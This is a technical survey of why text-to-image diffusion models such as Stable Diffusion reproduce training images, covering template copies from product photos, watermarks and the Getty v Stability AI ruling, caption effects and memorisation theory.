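Duplicate filters compare whole images, so they can miss a background that many different pictures share. Most of the copies Webster found in Stable Diffusion 2 were template copies, which reproduce such a background and change one region. Watermarks are a more extreme case, because only a small logo repeats and the rest of the picture is different each time.

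### One room with many rugs

Webster identified template copies by comparing each output with its closest images in LAION-2B, using only the parts that stay the same:

$$L(c,m) = \min_{k,\,j}\ \lVert m \odot (\text{NN}_k(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{x}_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the output for caption $c$ from the $j$-th starting noise, and $\text{NN}_k(\hat{x}_j)$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, measured by CLIP embeddings. The mask $m$ is 0 in the region that varies and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying by the mask pixel by pixel, written $\odot$, removes differences inside the varying region from the distance. If the smallest distance over all neighbours and starting noises is close to zero, the output is a template copy.

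A program drew the masks, but Webster chose which outputs to check. He left out pictures with plain white backgrounds, which easily produce false matches. Many product photos have such backgrounds, so he probably missed some template copies.

Webster found that the training images behind template copies had fewer whole-image duplicates than those behind exact copies. But he saw that many of the images behind template copies had a very large number of near-duplicates that differed in only one region, such as photos of the same furniture on different carpets. The shared part was therefore probably repeated many times in the training data, but he didn't count the near-duplicates, so this isn't proven.

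An invented example shows how a filter can miss this kind of repetition. Suppose a shop has 100 photos of one room, each with a different rug. The rug fills 30% of the picture, and its pixels differ by 0.4 from one photo to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest is identical. The distance between any two photos is then

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.4^2 + 0.7 \times 0^2} \approx 0.22$$

A filter that removes images within 0.15 of each other would keep all 100 photos, even though the distance between them is zero when the rug is masked. It would catch them only if the rug filled less than about 14% of the picture. In each pass through the data, the model would train on the room 100 times and on each rug once, so we might expect it to copy the room and generate a new rug.

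A search for copies that uses a pixel test can fail in the same way. An output showing this room with a new rug could also be about 0.22 from each of the 100 photos, so a test with a limit of 0.15 would not count it as a copy. Such searches will therefore tend to miss copies of the same pictures that the filter left in the data.

When Hong and colleagues ran reverse image searches on memorised images, they often found over 100 pictures on the web with the same layout but different colours. Some showed shirts and rugs that were still on sale. The researchers suggest that repeated layouts explain why Stable Diffusion 2 still copies images after deduplication, but they did not test this.

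Online print-on-demand shops, which print a design on a shirt or blanket once somebody orders it, are a likely source of these layouts. They use software to paste each design onto a stock photo of the product, so one stock photo can turn into many product pictures, which may appear on several websites. Yarkoni and colleagues looked at published lists of duplicates in LAION and found that many variants of one photo were not marked as duplicates of each other.

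### Copies from ordinary product phrases

Yarkoni and colleagues used this idea to find template copies without the training data. They asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand shops that appear in LAION-5B, then took product categories from March 2021 archives of the shops' websites, shortly before LAION's last web data was collected. This gave them 108 phrases, which they put into short prompts to generate 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

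To find repeated layouts, they cut the product out of every picture using image segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. They compared what was left using CLIP and examined any group of two or more pictures with a similarity above 0.95. The segmentation missed many cases, so they also checked the pictures by eye. They then tried to find the original photos using Google Lens and the shops' websites.

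Of the 108 phrases, 43 led to copies. The number of layouts the team found rose steadily as it tried more phrases, so a longer list would probably have revealed others.

Phrases and layouts don't match one to one. "iPhone Wallet" and "Galaxy Cover" led to the same layout, for example, while "Throw Pillow" led to several. A user therefore doesn't need to know the caption of any particular training image to get a copy.

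The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, and the team could identify one of the people in the copied photos by name. Earlier studies mostly extracted portraits by typing the person's name, but here the user asks only for a shirt and may well assume that the person wearing it is invented. The people in the original photos had agreed to model clothes for a shop, but not necessarily to appear in an image generator's output. Even when the generator distorted a face, a tattoo or haircut could identify the person.

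The team searched two collections of real prompts to find out whether people use such phrases. The phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, or about one in 560, and in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts from DiffusionDB, or about one in 2,200. The team tried 35 of the shortest prompts containing these phrases, and 15 of them, including "Walter White wall mural", produced template copies. Short prompts contain little besides the product phrase, so longer ones may produce copies less often.

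Somepalli and colleagues found about 1,200 likely copies in version 2.1 in a search that used 100,000 prompts. We would expect only about 45 of those prompts to contain one of these phrases, so the phrases could account for at most about 4% of the likely copies. Some of the other prompts may also have triggered template copies.

In each question, the 70 volunteers saw an original photo and two outputs from the same prompt, and chose which outputs, if any, contained copied elements. Their answers largely agreed with the team's judgements. Using the same prompt for both outputs was a good control, because two pictures of a T-shirt will look somewhat alike even without copying. But the volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and saw only 56 selected originals, so the study doesn't measure how often the model copies.

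The volunteers also recognised copies that are hard to detect with standard similarity scores. Some outputs combined parts of several photos, such as a tattoo from one and hair from another. Others reproduced a room with a slightly different lamp.

Yarkoni and colleagues also tried BE-PRSS, a published method for detecting and preventing copies of parts of images. It caught 72% of the template copies, but only 52% of the images it flagged were copies. To prevent copying, BE-PRSS uses reworded versions of the prompt, and the team supplied 25 for each phrase. Of the 43 phrases, the number that produced a copy in at least one of three attempts fell from 28 to 22, but some of the new pictures no longer showed the requested product.

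Some of this small drop could be due to chance, because each phrase was tried only three times, and 15 phrases that had produced copies earlier produced none even without the remedy. But rewording should have a limited effect anyway, because the new prompt still has to name the product, and that name may be enough to trigger the copy.

### The coffee-mug test

The evidence from product phrases doesn't prove that repeated layouts cause template copies, since nobody controlled what the model was trained on. Yarkoni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures they made themselves. They photographed a coffee mug next to an iPhone in three places in their lab, then covered part of each photo with various simple patterns. The model reproduced the layouts exactly, and also produced blends and slightly altered versions of them.

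For a more realistic test, they used Photoshop to insert designs into three professional product pictures of mugs, much as a print-on-demand shop would. This time the model didn't reproduce any layout exactly, but it still blended layouts and copied individual objects.

The test supports the idea that a model can learn a repeated background even when no complete picture is repeated. But a model that trains on only three layouts sees each one far more often than it would in a web-scale dataset. Copying was also weaker with the more realistic pictures, so the test doesn't show how many product photos it takes for a model to copy a layout exactly.

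The team also tested whether a layout can spread to other products. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a background from a T-shirt photo had appeared behind a tank top, but shops often use one background for several products, so the model could have learned that combination from its training data. The team trained the model on added pictures of mugs and asked it for a "tea cup", and the backgrounds resembled those in the mug pictures. This is better evidence that layouts can spread, because the team knew the added pictures included no tea cups. Blocking a list of known product phrases would therefore probably not stop all copies of a layout.

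### Watermarks in different versions of Stable Diffusion

The picture agency Getty Images puts a translucent grey banner with its name across the pictures on its website, and customers get a clean version only when they buy a licence. Its subsidiary iStock does the same. Stable Diffusion sometimes adds these watermarks to new pictures. Much of what we know about this comes from *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the High Court of Justice's November 2025 judgment in a case that Getty brought in London.

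The technical experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion produces watermarks because it was trained on watermarked images, and that those images were probably varied. If the watermark had appeared only on many copies of one photograph, the model would have memorised the whole photograph. Removing duplicate photographs therefore can't stop the model from producing watermarks, since thousands of different photographs may carry the same one.

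How often watermarks appear depends heavily on the prompt. One user told Getty in October 2022 that a prompt had produced iStock watermarks in well over half of the images. The words "vector art" often produced iStock watermarks in version 1, and "news photo" could produce Getty ones. Stability AI tried 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB on four versions, with about four images per prompt, and got no watermarks. The experts thought this test probably underestimated the rate, because DiffusionDB may contain an unusual number of prompts from artists. They thought Getty's own tests probably overestimated it, because many of the prompts were based on Getty captions. The judge concluded that none of the tests gave a reliable rate.

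She instead had to decide whether at least one person in the UK had probably come across a watermark in ordinary use of each version:

| Version | Watermarks in Getty's tests | Watermarks in ordinary UK use, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Getty Images and iStock | Getty Images and iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty Images | Getty Images |
| XL | One distorted Getty Images watermark | None shown |
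| 1.6 | Three images with Getty Images watermarks | None shown |

Stability AI released XL and version 1.6 in 2023, so version 1.6 is newer than version 2 despite its number. Getty tried 2,600 times to produce watermarks with XL and version 1.6 and failed. The four images in the table came from other tests, which used Getty captions or reworded versions of them.

The improvement probably came from better filtering of watermarked images before training, although the newer models differ in other ways too. From version 1.2, the developers dropped images that a program rated as more likely than not to have a watermark, but enough remained that versions 1 and 2 still produced watermarks. In February 2023, a Stability AI employee wrote that watermarks were in "half of the data" for a model in development. A month later, another reported that an early version of XL was adding a watermark to every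 other picture. Staff discussed removing watermarked images before the release, and the judge inferred that this had largely worked.

Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim. According to the law firm CMS, Getty's success was limited to isolated, historic cases of iStock watermarks and, for version 2.1, Getty Images watermarks.

### Whether the model is an infringing copy

Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs under UK copyright law. As far as the evidence showed, the model was trained abroad, so Getty relied on a rule against importing or distributing infringing copies. Getty said the rule covered the model because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

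The judge rejected this claim. She accepted that something intangible, such as software, can be an infringing copy, but only if it stores or reproduces the protected work. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the model's weights, but she wrote that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The High Court of Justice's ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI is weak guidance for a photographer whose picture Stable Diffusion reproduces, because the case did not test what happens when a model has memorised a particular photograph. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images. But Getty did not claim that the model contained copies of its works, and the court had no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Getty had also dropped its claim about infringing outputs after Stability AI blocked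 the prompts that produced them.

The size of the model doesn't settle that question either, because the model is too small to hold all of its training images but has ample room for a few. According to the judgment, the weights of version 1 take up 3.44 gigabytes, while LAION-5B takes up around 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much. In the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses, the hundred or so images extracted from version 1.4 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* would take up about 7 megabytes, or 0.2% of the file.

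In December 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said no court had considered the question for an AI model before and that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending in its case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

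### Would a looser filter catch shared layouts?

Webster suggests that removing template copies may require a looser filter, such as SemDeDup. This method looks for "semantic duplicates", images with very similar content even if their pixels differ. He did not test whether SemDeDup would reduce template copying.

The best evidence that a looser filter could help comes from OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2. The team found no copies after removing near-duplicates, including variants of the same drawing, such as a clock showing different times. These variants are much like pictures of one room with different rugs, but a clock's hands fill much less of the picture than a large rug, so the cl ​ock drawings were probably easier to match.

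SSCD might catch many shared layouts too, since it gives high scores to cards with the same portrait but different words. Stability AI tested a loose SSCD filter while developing Stable Diffusion 3. If it used a similar filter for version 3.5, this could partly explain why Yarkoni and colleagues found less template copying in version 3.5 than in version 1.4. However, the two models also differ in design.

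SemDeDup could be less precise because images with similar content don't always share a layout. It may score photos of two different living rooms with similar rugs as more alike than two photos of the same room, one with a plain rug and one with a brightly patterned rug. A threshold loose enough to group the photos of the same room might then also remove one of the photos of different rooms.

It could also remove a large share of the data. According to Webster, CLIP models could do without half of LAION-400M, and the same share of LAION-2B would be more than a billion images. Losing them may harm an image generator more than CLIP, because the generator has to learn what each variant looks like. In the invented example, keeping one photo of the room would mean losing 99 rug designs. However, human evaluators did not judge the pictures from OpenAI's model to be worse after filtering, so the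 loss may not be noticeable overall.

A developer could keep a few photos from each group instead of one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by López Amado and colleagues, images added to the training set with up to four copies each almost never appeared in the outputs. The safe number could be quite different for a text-to-image model, because a prompt can steer it towards one layout.

Another option is to mask the product before looking for duplicates, as Yarkoni and colleagues did with generated images. This would target repeated backgrounds, but it requires running a segmentation model on every image, and the one they used missed many cases. Masking would also work badly for products on a plain white background. With the products removed, these pictures all look the same, so the filter could discard photographs that share only a white background.

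None of these filters would remove watermarks, because watermarked photographs can be completely different from one another. Developers also need a separate, accurate program to detect watermarks. Version 2 still produced Getty watermarks even though its developers had probably filtered out many of the watermarked images.

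## Experiments on captions, repetition and dataset size

Duplicate filters compare pictures, but a text-to-image model learns each picture together with a caption. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues tested the effect of captions by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion (continuing its training on a small dataset). Their models copied almost as much from data without duplicates as from data with them, and the amount of copying depended heavily on the captions. This is good evidence that captions are a second cause of copying. But the models were trained on each image far more often than Stable Diffusion originally was, so the experiments don't show how much copying captions cause in a model trained on billions of images.

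### Fine-tuning with and without duplicates

All the models started from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The team fine-tuned some of them on Imagenette, a collection of photographs from ten ImageNet categories, and others on random samples of 10,000 or 100,000 captioned images from LAION-2B. Imagenette has no captions, so the team supplied them.

Each model trained for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step. For the 10,000 LAION images, this amounts to about 160 passes through the dataset. The team then generated 4,000 images with the same kind of captions as in training and measured copying with the dataset similarity score, the SSCD score that only 5% of outputs exceed.

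To imitate duplicates, they made some images more likely to come up during training. At a factor of 5, the model saw a repeated image five times as often as the others. In full duplication, the caption was the same each time, while in partial duplication it varied. The most important comparison used the 10,000 LAION images:

| Training data | Dataset similarity score |
|---|---|
| No duplicates | 0.638 |
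| Partial duplication, factor 5 | 0.576 |
| Full duplication, factor 5 | 0.663 |

Full duplication raised the score by only 0.025. Without any duplicates, 5% of the outputs, about 200 images, still scored above 0.638, well over the usual threshold of 0.5. Version 2.1 had a much lower score before fine-tuning, so its original training does not fully explain the copying. The score doesn't measure how many outputs were copies, but a lot of copying remained after the duplicates were removed.

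A factor of 5 is small compared with LAION-2B, where some pictures have hundreds or thousands of duplicates, so deduplication could make a much larger difference there. In a separate test, more repetition generally led to more copying, but with the 10,000 LAION images the score rose until the repetition factor reached 10, then fell. The team doesn't explain the fall, but perhaps very frequent images took up so much of the training that the model memorised fewer of the others.

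Partial duplication had a lower score than no duplication. Somepalli and colleagues compare a caption to a key that retrieves a picture from the model's memory. If a picture has several captions, the model associates it less strongly with each one.

Under full duplication, however, the LAION images kept their original web captions, while the varied captions came from BLIP, a program that describes images. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the kind of caption rather than the variety.

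The extent of this protection is also unclear. The main text reports that copying fell with more partial duplication, but the appendix reports that scores rose with repetition on both datasets. The appendix suggests that BLIP's captions for Imagenette pictures were so similar that partial duplication was close to full duplication.

### Captions as keys

The team compared four kinds of captions on Imagenette, using a separate model for each. The captions were "An image" for every picture, only the name of the picture's category, a BLIP description of each picture, and six random word pieces per picture.

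The model trained with one shared caption copied least, and the one trained with BLIP descriptions copied most. This makes sense because a shared caption doesn't distinguish one picture from another. Random captions do, but they led to less copying than BLIP descriptions, so copying seems to be greatest when the caption also fits the picture.

However, the BLIP model also learned the dataset better in general. Its FID, a measure of how much the outputs as a group differ from the training images, was 17.7, compared with 39.8 to 47.4 for the other three models. Copying itself lowers FID, so we can't tell how much of the higher similarity came from copying and how much from a better overall match.

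The text encoder stayed fixed in these tests, as in the original training of Stable Diffusion. When the team trained it too, copying increased with every kind of caption, especially BLIP and random captions. Training the encoder probably helps the model distinguish similar captions. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports a related result for CLIP models, though this is only indirect evidence about image generators. In those models, the text encoder memorised more than the image encoder, and varying the captions reduced memorisation more than varying the images.

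In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gu, Du and colleagues trained one model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without labels and another on the same images with a unique label for each. The first model produced no copies among 10,000 outputs, while more than 65% of the second model's outputs were copies.

The test counted an output as a copy only if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A copy of a picture with a near-duplicate would usually fail this test, because both versions would be close to the output. Most of the copies found must therefore have been of pictures without near-duplicates, and deduplication would not have prevented them.

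In models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, labels assigned at random led to about as much copying as true ones. With 5,000 images, increasing the number of different random labels from one to 1,000 raised the share of copies from about 10% to over 90%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that random captions work less well than fitting ones, but the text encoder may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues let the model learn its own representation of each label, while Somepalli and colleagues used a fixed encoder that may not have separated random captions well. When they trained the encoder instead, random captions led to much more copying.

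Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the whole denoising network of Stable Diffusion on parts of Imagenette. Naming the category in the caption made copies two to four times as common:

| Training images | Copies with the caption "a picture" | Copies with the category named |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.0% | 46.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Ten categories give only ten different captions, so even a rough description can increase copying. The table also shows how quickly copying fell as the dataset grew.

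### Which part of the caption matters

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* explains mathematically how a caption can bring back its picture. At the first step of generation, the input is pure noise. Without a caption, the best prediction is close to the average of all training images, $\mu$. But if training has made the loss on a picture $x^*$ and its caption low enough, the prediction with the caption is already close to $x^*$. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions into approximately

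$$\mu + s\,(x^* - \mu)$$

where $s$ is the guidance scale. At the usual setting of 7.5, guidance multiplies the difference between the memorised picture and the average by 7.5. The next step starts from the result, so even the prediction without a caption begins to move towards the memorised picture.

This fits Webster's observation that a memorised caption often produces a recognisable picture after one step. But the derivation assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions, and it takes a low loss as given, so it doesn't explain why the model learned that picture so well.

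Kim and No's 2026 study of CLIP embeddings changes our understanding of which part of a prompt triggers copying. They ran further tests on the repeated end markers that fill out short prompts in version 1.4. When they kept the vectors for the words and the first marker but blanked out the repeats, the average similarity to the original output fell to 0.07. When they instead put the first marker's vector in every position, including those of the words, the similarity was still 0.49.

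They also swapped these vectors between two prompts. Swapping only the first end marker's vector had no visible effect, but swapping the vectors of its repeats as well made the model produce the other prompt's picture.

CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the vector for the end marker can contain information from every word before it. Changing one word in the prompt changes this vector and can therefore still prevent a copy. But once the encoder has processed the prompt, the vectors for the individual words contribute little to the copy.

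Some of these tests are hard to interpret because blanking out the repeats also badly damaged the pictures. A damaged picture will have a low similarity score whatever the model has memorised. The test that replaced the repeats with exclamation marks is more convincing, because the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before.

The study therefore refines the idea that captions act as keys. In version 1.4, the key is mainly a summary of the whole caption. A specific caption can still be a good key because its summary is also specific.

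The repeated end markers can't be the whole explanation, though they probably strengthen the effect. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, which doesn't repeat the end marker, and captions still had a large effect. The CIFAR-10 models of Gu and colleagues had no text to pad.

In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubled the weight of the words in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and cut the weight of the repeated markers that fill the rest of the prompt to a tenth. The average SSCD score on memorised prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.21. If copying depended mainly on the vectors for the words, we would expect doubling their weight to increase it.

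But the change also affected the overall strength of the text signal. When the team kept the total weight constant, the score fell only to 0.38, so about half of the original drop may have come from changing the total weight.

The full method also spreads the model's attention over neighbouring parts of the prompt. It reduced template copies in DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder, from 56 to 29 of 144 outputs. This suggests that how a model uses its caption affects copying outside Stable Diffusion too, although the method changes several things at once.

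A few words in a prompt can also trigger copying, as with the phrase that made the model reproduce one particular sofa. In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) looked for groups of similar pictures in LAION-400M whose captions shared certain words. In one group, about 2,800 captions contained the word "starry", usually alongside "night" and "Van Gogh". They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of several prompts containing these words.

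When the prompt was just "Van Gogh starry night", 65% of the outputs closely resembled the original painting. The figure was 36% for an absurd prompt about a rubber wader under a starry night, which didn't mention Van Gogh.

The team measured resemblance with CLIP and set the threshold by hand, so these figures probably include pictures that share only Van Gogh's style. Still, they suggest a weakness of partial duplication, which is that different captions can share a phrase that is enough to reproduce the picture. Varying the captions should help most if no such phrase remains. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* uses varied descriptions of each training image to reduce memorization.

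### Training time, dataset size and simple pictures

Copying also increased the longer Somepalli and colleagues trained their models. Throughout training, partial duplication led to the least copying and full duplication to the most, so varied captions seem to slow memorisation.

Models trained on more images copied less. The team trained models on different fractions of the 100,000 LAION images but kept the number of training steps the same. A model that used a tenth of the images was therefore trained on each one about 160 times, compared with about 16 times for a model that used all of them. The reduction in copying may come from repeating each image less often rather than from the greater variety of images.

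Models can copy from small datasets even without captions. In their 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues examined three models trained on celebrity faces. The model trained on 300 faces mostly produced images extremely similar to its training data. With 3,000 faces, clear copies still occurred but were infrequent. With the full set of about 30,000, the closest outputs resembled training images but were not identical. The team saw a similar trend with datasets of up to 8,189 flower pictures.

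They later described these datasets as having no duplicates, but the 2022 study reports a few repeats or near-repeats in the full set of faces. Even so, repeats can hardly explain why copying was most common in the smallest set. The comparison is also imperfect because the team trained the two smaller face models and downloaded the largest.

Stable Diffusion copies some images from a dataset of billions, which may seem surprising if copying fades near 30,000 images. Somepalli and colleagues think captions partly explain this. That is plausible, but Stable Diffusion also had many duplicates in its data and a different design. The experiment with unique labels tests this idea better because the two models trained on the same 50,000 images.

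Models may copy simple images more easily. For a model trained on 10,000 LAION images without duplicates, the team took the training image closest to each output and measured its complexity by its entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar brightness, and by its size as a JPEG file. The correlations with the SSCD score were -0.32 and -0.29, so outputs tended to be more similar to their closest training image when that image was simple.

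These correlations are highly statistically significant but fairly weak, since a correlation of -0.32 explains only about 10% of the variation in the scores. SSCD's false matches on plain pictures may also cause some of the correlation.

Gu and colleagues found a related effect without using SSCD. They looked for the largest training set at which at least 90% of a model's outputs were copies. It was about 1,000 images at the normal CIFAR-10 size of 32 × 32 pixels, and about 8,000 when they shrank the images to 8 × 8. A small image is not quite the same as a simple picture at full size, but it also gives the model less to learn, so the result suggests that models copy simple images more readily. This fits OpenAI's report that almost all the copies it found before deduplication were simple vector graphics.

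### From small datasets to billions of images

The main weakness of the fine-tuning experiments is how often they repeated each image. Even without duplicates, training on the smaller LAION sample used each image about 160 times. An image would have needed nearly 800 entries in LAION-2B to be used that often in the first training stage of Stable Diffusion 1.1. The score of 0.638 therefore shows that a model can copy images repeated many times in training even if the dataset contains no duplicates, but not that Stable Diffusion would copy an image with a single entry.

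The gap is even larger for the experiment with unique labels, because Gu and colleagues trained that model for up to 12,000 passes through the data. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 500 passes through 2,500 images, because a small dataset leads to memorisation more directly. This makes it easier to study how copying works, but the resulting rates don't measure how common copying is in ordinary models.

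Somepalli and colleagues defend their approach by noting that Stability AI and CompVis also trained Stable Diffusion in stages, using smaller and more selective datasets in the later ones. The comparison is fair in principle, but those later datasets contained many millions of images, not 10,000. Naseh and colleagues object that fine-tuning a model on part of its original training data may itself increase memorisation. The low score of version 2.1 before fine-tuning supports their concern.

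Dataset size could also have a different effect in larger models. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) found that copying started later in training with larger datasets, in experiments on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Marion and Wu suspect that in most practical cases training ends before copying starts, but say it isn't clear whether all their findings apply to larger models and datasets. Even if copying starts later on average, a model could memorise some images much earlier.

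In the test with large groups of near-identical pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied only from groups with similar captions. This is the best evidence on captions from a full-size model, and it agrees with the fine-tuning results on full and partial duplication. But all the pictures in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test had many duplicates, so it can't show whether a specific caption is enough to make a web-scale model copy a picture that has no duplicates.

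Captions have also changed since these experiments. According to *i1* (2026), most newer text-to-image models are trained on machine-written captions, and long captions produce stronger models. A long description may fit only one picture, so it could prompt a copy of that picture more reliably than a typical web caption. But few users would type anything close to it unless a program expanded their short prompt into a long description, as *i1* recommends. The 2023 experiments tested web captions and short BLIP descriptions, so we don't know whether long captions increase or reduce copying in practice.

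## Why a model can reproduce an image it saw once

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would produce only copies of its training images, even if the dataset had no duplicates. Real models mostly produce new pictures because they never reach that minimum. The theory of how they fall short of it helps explain why duplicates matter so much and why removing them may not be enough.

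### The denoiser that minimises the loss

Predicting the noise in an image is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because subtracting the noise and rescaling recovers it. Suppose a dataset contains images $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with $n_i$ copies of image $x_i$. The network receives a noisy input $x_t$, which could have come from any of these images. Under squared error, the best guess of the clean image is the average of the $x_i$, weighted by their probabilities given $x_t$.

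Bayes' rule gives those probabilities. The chance that the program picked $x_i$ is proportional to $n_i$. The chance that noise then turned $x_i$ into $x_t$ follows a bell curve in the distance between them, after fading $x_i$ by the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The best prediction is therefore

$$D^*(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i\,e^{-d_i^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{-d_j^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}, \qquad d_i = \lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert$$

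Gu and colleagues derive the same result as a sum over dataset entries, where a repeated image simply appears several times.

The ratio of two weights shows what happens during generation:

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{n_1}{n_2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

As the noise disappears, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ approaches zero and the exponential grows without limit. The nearest image ends up with all the weight, no matter how many copies the other images have, and the last step returns that image.

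A model that fit its training images perfectly and used no captions would output an image with 100 copies in the training set 100 times as often as an image with one. Deduplication would make the two equally common, but every output would still be a copy.

### Two images and one caption

If the model uses captions, the sum includes only dataset entries with the caption in the prompt. Suppose images A and B share a caption, and A occurs 100 times while B occurs once. At very high noise, the input contains almost no trace of either image, so the exponential factors are nearly equal and the weights depend on the number of copies:

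| Captions | Weights before deduplication | Weights after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share a caption | A: 100/101, B: 1/101 | A: 1/2, B: 1/2 |
| Each has its own caption, and the prompt is A's | A: 1 | A: 1 |

If A and B share a caption, the model's first prediction before deduplication is almost exactly A, whatever the starting noise. After deduplication, the first prediction is an even blend of A and B, and which one the model goes on to generate depends on the starting noise. If A and B have separate captions, the number of copies cancels out (100/100 equals 1/1), so deduplication makes no difference to a model that minimises the loss perfectly.

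López Amado and colleagues show that, in this formula, a caption acts like a duplication count because it changes only the weights of the training images. They also work out how the number of copies compares with an image's distance from the rest of the data. Take an image that makes up a small share $\theta$ of the dataset and whose only neighbour lies at distance $d$. If the perfect denoiser processes this image over and over at one noise level, the image stays in place up to a level of about

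$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\theta)}}$$

Doubling the distance doubles this limit, while doubling the number of copies, from one in 10,000 entries to two, raises it by only about 4%. A model can therefore memorize an unusual image as strongly as a heavily repeated one.

The trained CIFAR-10 models only partly followed the formula. Between 8 and 800 copies, the limit rose by a factor of 1.38, as expected from a logarithm. But the limit was about seven times higher for images with eight copies than for images with one. The trained networks had apparently come close to the perfect solution for the repeated images but not for most of the others.

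### Why most outputs are new

*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) argues that diffusion models can produce new images only because they fall short of the perfect solution.

Limited capacity is one reason a model doesn't copy every training image, since a network with too few weights can't represent a formula that contains them all. In Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a model would almost entirely copy a training set of up to a little over 1,000 images. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised that limit to about 5,000. Adding layers raised the limit at first and then lowered it, so it doesn't depend only on the number of weights.

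Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions first. At low noise, the perfect denoiser changes abruptly at the boundary between the area closest to one training image and the area closest to another. A network that smooths over these boundaries mixes features of neighbouring images and so creates pictures that are not in the dataset.

The third reason is limited training time. A network may eventually learn the abrupt changes, but developers usually stop training before it does.

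### Two timescales in training

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long a model trains before it starts copying its training images. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies.

With the study's standard network, the generated faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces were in the dataset. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. The model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million.

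A larger dataset therefore leaves a longer period in which the model makes good pictures without copying. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network's size, the researchers expect copying never to start, because the network can't represent the perfect solution.

The two timescales can be explained with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns and training can be solved exactly. The error splits into independent parts, each with its own value of $\lambda$, that shrink in proportion to $e^{-c\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time and $c$ is a constant. The parts with large $\lambda$ shrink quickly and correspond to broad patterns that any sample of the same data would have. The parts that encode the particular training examples have much smaller $\lambda$, and the time they need to shrink grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

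Copying starts later with larger datasets even when models see each of their images equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by training models on 128 to 512 faces and using the whole dataset in every step, so that after the same number of steps, every model had seen each of its images the same number of times. This rules out the simpler explanation that copying is delayed only because a model sees each image less often when there are more of them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) derives the same proportional relationship in a different way and also finds that it hardly depends on the number of images per step.

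Memorisation seems to depend on each image's share of the loss, which is $k/n$ for an image with $k$ copies among $n$ entries. If so, a repeated image should behave like an image in a dataset of $n/k$ images, and the model should memorise it about $k$ times sooner.

For example, a face with 100 copies among 32,768 entries would be memorised after about 98,000 steps, just as the model was starting to make good pictures, so the developers would have no chance to stop training in time. This is only a rough extrapolation, because Bonnaire and colleagues didn't train on duplicates and measured when copying began in general, not for a chosen image.

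*When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), a study of small networks with few layers, concludes that duplicates make a network fit the repeated points better at the expense of the others, much as a smaller dataset would. If so, a model trained without the duplicates should not memorise a previously repeated image until it starts to memorise ordinary ones. Whether it ever copies the image depends on how long training continues after that.

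### From the first denoising step to a copy

Training theory explains how a model comes to memorise an image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* follows what happens when somebody then types its caption. The error in the predicted picture is tied to the error in the predicted noise:

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x^*\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

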